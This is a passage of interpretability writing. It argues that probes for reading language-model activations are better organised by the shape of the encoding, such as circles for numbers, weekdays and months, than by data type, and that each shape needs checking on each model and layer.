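The part of a tool that reads activations is better specialised by the shape of the encoding than by data type. A model can encode a data type differently from other models, as OLMo 2 32B does in its number embeddings. Different data types can also have similar encodings, as numbers, weekdays and months do, and the same parametric probe reads all three. A probe for circles could be used wherever a circle fits the encoding, and a lookup table wherever no regular shape fits.

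The data type still matters for every part of the method around the reader. It suggests which shapes to try first, and it determines which values researchers can hold out, what realistic text looks like and which interventions make sense. For example, researchers studying dates have to account for the fact that 31 April doesn't exist, because a probe for circles doesn't include that information. Researchers working on DNA, tables and proteins also mostly adapted these parts.

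Researchers who organise tools by shape also have to establish the shape for each model, and perhaps separately for the first and last layers, where number probes work less well. They would therefore need to run a short test on held-out values whenever they apply a library of shapes to a new model. This is more work than assuming all models encode dates alike, but much less than designing a new tool.
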